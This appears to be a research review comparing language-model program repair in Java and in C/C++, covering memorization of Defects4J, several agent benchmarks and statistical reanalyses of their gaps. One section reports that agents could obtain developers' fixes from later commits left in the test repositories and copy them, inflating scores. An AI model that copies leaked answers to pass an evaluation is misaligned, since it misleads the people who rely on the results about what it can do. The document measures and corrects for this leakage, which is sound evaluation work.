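The drops on Defects4J are statistically significant but amount to only 5% to 10% of the original scores. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this pattern if the models remembered parts of Defects4J and little of GitBug-Java, although a test on 35 bugs could easily miss a drop of three points.

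In a later paper on the same experiment, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) also cover four open models and report larger drops. On Defects4J, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35.1% to 19.1%, and StarCoder 2 from 13.9% to 6.1%. But for each model they counted only bugs that it had repaired at least once in their original form, and that selection alone produces a drop.

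Suppose a model has a 5% chance of repairing a certain bug on each attempt, in both the original and rewritten versions. In ten attempts at the original, it will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, and in those cases its average success rate will be 12.5%. Its average on the rewritten version will still be 5%. StarCoder 2's result looks much like this. The thesis avoids the problem by applying the same filter to both versions.

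The later paper adds one piece of evidence that rewriting disrupts memory. Among the files most predictable to Gemma 2 27B, the lower a file's NLL, the more the model's success tended to fall after rewriting (rank correlation 0.303, p = 0.001). The correlation was weaker for Llama and Mistral, and not statistically significant for StarCoder 2. If the rewrites had only made the code harder to read, that would not obviously explain why success fell most on familiar files.

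### Scores on newer Java projects

A project can still be familiar to a model after one of its functions is rewritten, because the input still includes the names of the project's classes and methods, which the model may have learned from other files. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* shows how familiar models can be with popular Python projects. The best models named the file that needed changing with up to 76% accuracy from the issue description alone.

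Testing models on newer Java projects is therefore a better way to estimate how much of the Java score depends on familiarity. If their scores also fall there, that part of the drop can be explained without the change of language.

De Koning and colleagues report how often each model succeeded on the bugs it could repair at all, and the thesis gives the total number of single-function bugs in each benchmark. Combining these figures gives each model's success rate on all the unrewritten bugs.

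| Model | Defects4J (520 bugs) | GitBug-Java (52 bugs) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.8% | 48.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 16.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 16.0% | 48% |

All three models did worse on the newer bugs, and GPT-4o's success rate fell by nearly two thirds even though both sets of bugs are in Java. The later paper implies that the researchers tested more than 52 bugs from GitBug-Java, which would make the success rates there even lower.

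These drops are much larger than those caused by natural rewriting on Defects4J, so memorizing the exact text of functions seems to explain little of the difference between the two benchmarks. Familiarity with the older projects could explain more, but so could harder bugs in GitBug-Java.

GitBug-Java may also contain code that is familiar to the models. Of its 52 single-function bugs, 37 come from one project, Traccar, and six from Jsoup, which is also in Defects4J. According to De Koning and colleagues, the models' training data ends in October or November 2023, after the last of these bugs was fixed. The training data may therefore include some of the fixes, though probably in fewer copies than the Defects4J fixes.

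Few bugs are certainly newer than the model being tested. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025) describes two sets of Java bugs fixed after the training cutoffs of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, but the sets contain only 44 and 29 single-function bugs. Su and colleagues found 41 Java bugs from 11 projects that postdate the release of DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, and none that postdate the release of GPT-6-Luna.

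Sets of this size give only rough estimates. If a model correctly repaired 4 of 41 bugs, the 95% Wilson interval for its repair rate would be about 4% to 23%. That range includes DeepSeek-Coder's rates on both BugsC++ (5.7%) and Defects4J (19.5%), so the result could not show which rate is typical.

### What familiarity could do to the gap

If DeepSeek-Coder's 19.5% on Defects4J fell by 49.48%, the average drop that Li and colleagues measured, it would be about 9.8%. Its Java rate would then be 1.7 times its rate on BugsC++ instead of 3.4 times. The table compares this with two other adjustments.

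| Adjustment to the Java score | Java repair rate | Ratio to BugsC++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini's fall after natural rewriting (10%) | 17.4% | 3.1 |
| Average fall on Defects4J-Trans (49.48%) | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder's own fall on Defects4J-Trans (52.1%) | 9.3% | 1.6 |

None of these adjusted rates is an estimate of what DeepSeek-Coder would score on unfamiliar Java code. Defects4J-Trans probably overstates the effect of memory, because its dead code and double negations make repair harder. It could also understate the effect of familiarity, because the projects stay the same. GPT-4o-mini is a different model and received more information, so the drop in its score may not apply to DeepSeek-Coder at all.

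The small number of C++ repairs adds uncertainty. With DeepSeek-Coder's own drop, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.7 to 3.8, which includes both no gap (a ratio of 1) and the original gap.

The calculation also leaves the C++ score unchanged, although C++ projects are public too. Most of the BugsC++ repositories are in The Stack, and the fixes in Defects4C date from 2015 to 2023, so models from 2023 and 2024 could have trained on many of them. If memorization also raised the C++ scores, adjusting only the Java score makes the gap look too small.

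Still, the Java fixes probably appear more often in models' training data. The Defects4J repository stores each fix as a patch, and De Koning and colleagues point out that benchmark fixes also reappear in blog posts, papers and other repositories. A typical C++ fix may exist mainly as a few lines in its project's current source code, with nothing linking them to a bug.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the gap between scores on Defects4C and Defects4J that C and C++ repair needs more research. That may be right, but if the Java scores are inflated, part of the gap comes from using Defects4J for the comparison.

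The low scores on Defects4C make it unlikely that the models had memorised most of its fixes, since a model that had should have repaired far more than 9% of the bugs. But even a few memorised fixes can inflate a low score considerably. GPT-4's 9.0% corresponds to about 31 of the 350 bugs. If ten of those repairs were memorised, its score without them would be about 6%.

A model could also score low because it had trained on the fixes but could not recall them, or because the bugs were hard. Rewriting the bugs in BugsC++ and Defects4C, as Li and colleagues did with those in Defects4J, would be more informative. If DeepSeek-Coder's score on BugsC++ also fell by half, the ratio of its Java score to its C++ score would return to about 3.4.

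## Java and C++ compared in whole-repository repair

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 22% of the Java issues in one large benchmark but only 12% of the C and C++ issues. By 2026 the gap was smaller on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, where eleven models resolved an average of 75% of issues in Java and 70% in C and C++. But the gap has not clearly shrunk everywhere, as GPT-5.5 resolved 50.0% of Java issues and 34.8% of C and C++ issues in a set of newer issues from many more projects.

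Each of these scores combines the search for the faulty code, the fix, the build and the tests.

### The gap in 2025

ByteDance Seed published *Multi-SWE-bench* in April 2025 to test whether agents that did well on Python issues could also handle other languages. The benchmark has 1,632 issues from 39 repositories, including 128 in Java, 128 in C and 129 in C++. To build it, the team collected merged code changes that were linked to an issue and included new or modified tests. The team ran each project's full test suite on the old code, then with the new tests, then with both the new tests and the fix, and kept the 2,456 changes that made tests pass without breaking others. Hired programmers then checked whether each issue was clear and whether the tests matched it, and the team kept those that met its standard.

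Multi-SWE-bench tested nine models with three systems adapted from Python agents. MagentLess takes the model through a fixed series of steps, MSWE-agent gives it a set of special commands, and MopenHands lets it run ordinary commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest in all three languages. The table shows how many issues it resolved.

| System | Java (128) | C (128) | C++ (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
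| MagentLess | 18 (14.06%) | 3 (2.34%) | 4 (3.10%) |
| MSWE-agent | 30 (23.44%) | 11 (8.59%) | 15 (11.63%) |
| MopenHands | 28 (21.88%) | 11 (8.59%) | 19 (14.73%) |

With MopenHands, the gap between Java and C is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), but the gap between Java and C++ could be (p ≈ 0.14). Still, Java had the higher resolution rate in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and system, although in one of those the model resolved five issues in each language.

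The gap between Java and C++ depended heavily on the system. Averaged over the nine models, the Java rate was 4.3 times the C++ rate with MagentLess, 2.5 times with MSWE-agent and 1.4 times with MopenHands. Switching from MagentLess to MopenHands raised the average C++ rate from 2.9% to 6.6% but lowered the average Java rate from 12.6% to 9.1%. Weaker knowledge of C++ would not by itself explain this variation, because the models were the same with all three systems.

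ByteDance Seed suggests that models' training data contained less low-level code, such as memory management and pointer handling. It also points out that all three systems were designed for Python, so they may suit some of the new languages better than others.

### Do harder issues explain it?

The programmers who checked the issues also estimated how long a person would need to resolve each one. *Multi-SWE-bench* calls an issue easy if the estimate is 15 minutes or less, medium if it is up to an hour, and hard if it is longer. The C++ set has slightly more hard issues than the Java set. These are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with MopenHands:

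| Difficulty | Java | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 9 of 28 (32.1%) |
| Medium | 15 of 65 (23.1%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 59 (15.3%) |
| Hard | 0 of 36 (0%) | 1 of 44 (2.3%) | 1 of 42 (2.4%) |

Applying the C++ success rates to the Java mix of difficulty shows how much that mix matters:

$$\frac{27 \times \frac{9}{28} + 65 \times \frac{9}{59} + 36 \times \frac{1}{42}}{128} \approx 15.2\%$$

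Adjusting for the mix of difficulty raises the C++ score only from 14.7% to 15.2%, so that mix explains very little of the seven-point gap with Java. The same adjustment raises the C score from 8.6% to 9.1%.

But issues with the same difficulty label can still differ in the size of their fixes. The developers' fixes for medium issues average 204 changed lines in C++ and 36 in Java. For easy issues, the averages are 25 and 12. A few very large patches could account for much of the difference in averages. A person can also make a long, repetitive edit quickly, though such edits may be harder for agents. ByteDance Seed found that resolved rates fell sharply when the developers' fix was longer than 600 tokens or changed more than one file.

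On medium issues, a C++ patch also has to pass far fewer tests than a Java patch, an average of 41 (including 18 regression tests) compared with 378 (including 182). These counts are only roughly comparable because one test program can bundle many checks. If the C++ tests check less, more wrong C++ patches would count as resolved, and the measured gap between Java and C++ would be smaller than the real one.

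Badly matched tests can have the opposite effect. The programmers gave the tests their highest mark for covering the issue in 78% of the Java candidates they scored, 55% of those in C++ and 25% of those in C. *Multi-SWE-bench* excluded the worst cases but kept those with the second-highest mark, so some of the agents' valid repairs may have failed the tests, especially in C.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) show how much defective tasks can lower a score. They used a language model to flag tasks with problems such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. With three tries per task, five models solved between 26% and 34% of the clean tasks but only 4% to 8% of the flagged ones. The analysis covered five languages, but not Java, C or C++, so it doesn't estimate how many tasks in each of those three are defective.

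Defective tasks could also make the gap between Java and C++ look smaller than it is. Logstash, a tool for processing log data, supplies 38 of the 128 Java issues. *Kozuchi Agent* reports that its agent resolved none of them, and that every other system it lists had failed on the same 32. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on those 32, its Java rate on the remaining 96 issues was 29%, twice its C++ rate. But the 32 issues may be very hard rather than defective, since Logstash fixes average 212 lines. Only one of the 27 combinations of model and system resolved any hard Java issue.

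*Multi-SWE-bench* includes requests for new features and improvements as well as bug reports, so its scores do not measure bug repair alone. Bug fixes made up 23 of the 28 Java issues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved with MopenHands, 10 of the 11 in C and 14 of the 19 in C++. ByteDance Seed concludes that agents are best at fixing bugs, but it divides these counts by the total number of issues in each language instead of the number of bugs. The results could simply reflect that most of the issues are bugs.

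InfCode-C++ with GPT-5 later resolved 25.58% of the C++ issues, a higher rate than any of these nine models had reached in Java.

### Eleven models of 2026

Of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Multilingual, 43 are in Java, 30 in C and 12 in C++. Zheng and colleagues included all 300 in Claw-SWE-Bench and ran eleven models on them once each, using the agent program OpenClaw and a limit of one hour per issue.

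The table gives three of the results. The interval for each difference combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. An odds ratio above 1 favours Java.

| Model | Java | C and C++ | Difference in points (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 34 of 42 (81.0%) | 5.1 (−11 to 21) | 1.5 (0.5 to 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) | 14.6 (−3 to 31) | 2.5 (0.8 to 7.4) |
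| Kimi K2.6 | 30 of 43 (69.8%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) | −1.7 (−20 to 17) | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.3) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, including Claude Opus 4.7's, the largest among the eleven models. For a model that scores 86% on Java, the gap would be significant on a standard test only if the model resolved 28 or fewer of the 42 C and C++ issues (67%).

Nine of the eleven models scored higher in Java than in C and C++. All eleven attempted the same 85 issues, so a few unusually hard C issues would lower every model's score, which makes this weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. C and C++ were also not especially hard compared with other languages. Nine models scored higher on them than on the benchmark as a whole, and all eleven did worst in Go.

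These results are hard to compare directly with those of 2025. When scores are high, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in percentages, so the odds ratio is useful. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with MopenHands in 2025, the odds of success in Java were 2.1 times those in C and C++ combined. The average scores of the eleven newer models give a ratio of about 1.3, but the interval for each model in the table includes both 1, meaning no gap, and 2.1. The change could also come from differences between the issues in the two benchmarks, which have no shared set of tasks on which to compare old and new models.

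More recent models score so high on this benchmark that there is little room for a gap between Java and C or C++. LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6%, so even if all its failures were on C and C++ issues, it would have resolved 76% of those issues.

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give separate scores for C and C++, though the model they tested is not one of the strongest. They trained this open model, which has 124 billion parameters, on records of another model's attempts to resolve 300 issues, and compared different ways of collecting those attempts. The scores are averages over three training runs.

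| How the attempts were collected | Java (43) | C (30) | C++ (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| New attempts guided by earlier ones | 72.9% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

With the guided attempts, Java's lead over C and C++ combined fell from about 12 points to 4, while the Java score stayed the same. The training issues can hardly have taught the model much about C, since only three of the 300 were in C. The fall amounts to three to four issues, so it may be chance. If the results are treated as a single run, the 95% interval for the remaining four-point lead is about −15 to 23 points.

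### Fixes left in the repository's history

Zheng and colleagues found that the repositories in SWE-bench Multilingual's test environments still contained commits made after the bug report, including the developers' fix. The software that built the environments had removed such commits from Python repositories but not from those in other languages. An agent could therefore take a pull request number from the issue text, find the matching commit and copy the patch.

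Zheng and colleagues deleted the later commits and tested eight models again with OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, or about 24 of the 300 issues, while Kimi K2.6 lost 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Some of the losses could be ordinary variation between runs, but none of the eight models' scores rose, which suggests that the leaked fixes had helped.

The scores by language in the previous section come from repositories without the later commits. Zheng and colleagues do not report the losses by language, so it is unclear whether the leak had favoured Java or C++. The leak could easily have hidden a gap between them, because copying a finished patch takes about the same skill in any language.

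Other published scores may include this help. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, says its developers changed the SWE-Bench Pro environment so that agents could not read the answers in the Git log. Its description of SWE-bench Multilingual mentions no such change. Scores on that benchmark are hard to compare unless the testers state whether they removed the later commits.

### Newer issues from more projects

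A larger and more recent set of issues shows a wider gap. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a project's dependencies, builds the project, runs its tests and records the commands for reuse. The researchers used it to create 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, including 160 tasks in Java and 253 in C and C++. The tasks come from changes developers proposed in the summer of 2025 and the spring and summer of 2026, so models are less likely to have trained on the fixes.

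Using the agent program SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 resolved 50.0% of the Java issues and 34.8% of those in C and C++. If it attempted the full sets, these percentages correspond to 80 of 160 issues and 88 of 253. In that case, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), and the odds ratio is 1.9 in favor of Java (95% interval 1.3 to 2.8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar odds ratio of 2.1 on *Multi-SWE-bench*, although GPT-5.5 resolved far more issues in both language groups.

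This result comes from only one model in one agent program. Most of the older models in the same study did better in C and C++ than in Java, although, judging by their scores, they seem to have attempted an earlier batch of tasks. The C and C++ issues could also have been harder than the Java ones, since nobody matched the two sets for difficulty or fix size.

During construction of the benchmark, the setup agent produced a working build for 82.4% of the C and C++ issues with reliable descriptions and 78.0% of such Java issues. It then had to extract commands for rebuilding and testing the project and write a program to read the test results. It completed every step for 71% of the C and C++ issues and 73% of the Java issues. The build systems of C and C++ projects were therefore little harder for this agent to handle than those of Java projects. However, this comparison covers unmodified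 code, and an agent's own patch can still break the build.

### Writing a test that reproduces the bug

GPT-5.5's agent program may have contributed to its gap. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) tested four programs on an earlier step of repair, writing a test that reproduces the reported problem. It evaluated the models on a sample from *Multi-SWE-bench* with 40 issues each in Java, C and C++. A model succeeded if at least one of its tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and none failed after the fix.

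MopenHands and MSWE-agent, which is based on SWE-agent, each ran the same four models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The table shows their average success rates, followed by the scores of two stronger models.

| Program and model | Java | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSWE-agent, average of four models | 37.5% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| MopenHands, average of the same four | 43.8% | 51.9% | 39.4% |
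| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 52.5% |

Switching from MSWE-agent to MopenHands with the same model reduced the gap between Java and C++ from 26 points to 4. The average for C rose from half the Java rate to above it. Kusama and colleagues think MopenHands may do better because it lets the model run any command and adjust its approach based on the output. In 2025, the gap in issue resolution was also smaller with MopenHands than with MSWE-agent. If the original SWE-agent has the same weakness as MSWE-agent, GPT-5.5 might show a smaller gap on the newer issues when run with a different program.

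Claude Opus 5 reproduced 21 of the 40 C++ issues (52.5%) and one fewer in Java, so its C++ result is no evidence of a gap between the two languages. Kusama and colleagues describe C++ as particularly difficult because the model's C++ rate was below its 65.3% rate across all eight languages. With 40 issues, the 95% interval for the C++ rate runs from about 38% to 67%.

Kusama and colleagues suggest that the size of the C++ projects may partly explain the low rates. They report an average of 994,000 lines of code, the highest of the eight languages. *Multi-SWE-bench*, the source of the issues, lists no C++ project with more than 230,000 lines, so the two papers' line counts must use different methods. The developers' changes to the tests were also longest in C++, averaging 294 lines per issue.

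Some failures had more to do with a project's conventions than with C++. Catch2, a C++ testing library, has a test that runs many other tests and compares their combined output with a saved copy. In one case the agent wrote four tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But adding them changed the combined output, so the existing test failed and the attempt counted as unsuccessful.

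Similar problems occur in Java projects. In a test for a bug in the Jackson library, the agent reused a helper function that checks for a particular security message. The developers' fix removed the original crash but led to a different, ordinary error, so the test still failed.

Agents have probably improved at reproducing issues since 2025, when InfCode-C++ reproduced only 28.81% of its C++ issues. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the rates come from different samples and different rules for success.

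### Larger changes than a bug fix

Agents do not consistently perform better in Java on recent benchmarks of bigger tasks. *LoLBench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out long development proposals in large software systems. The best resolved rates in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, while the best rate in Python was 32.0%.

Partial progress differed much more. On average across 28 agents, patches passed 48.5% of the tests for new behaviour in C and C++ but only 6.0% in Java. An agent can therefore complete much of a C or C++ task without raising its resolved rate.

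In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), agents restructure code across several files without changing what it does. The best score was 34.6% in Java, by GLM-5, and 75.0% in C, by GPT-5.2. The best of several models' scores tends to exaggerate what any one model can do, especially in a language with few tasks. Still, the results give no sign that C was harder than Java for this kind of work.

The newest models can also handle languages that other benchmarks seldom cover. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) has 202 tasks in 13 such languages, about two thirds of them new features and a quarter major bug fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.5% on a single try, and GPT 6.1 Sol scored about three points lower. These results make it less likely that such models would fail in C++ merely because they had seen less C++ than Java.

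*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon mostly on C and C++, with 38 tasks in those languages and only six in Java, too few for a useful comparison. If a model solved three of the six Java tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its Java solve rate would run from 19% to 81%. Agents build on their own earlier code over a median of eight steps, and one task starts with writing a PHP interpreter, for which the reference solution has about 37,000 lines of C. The two models tied on the overall share of tasks solved.
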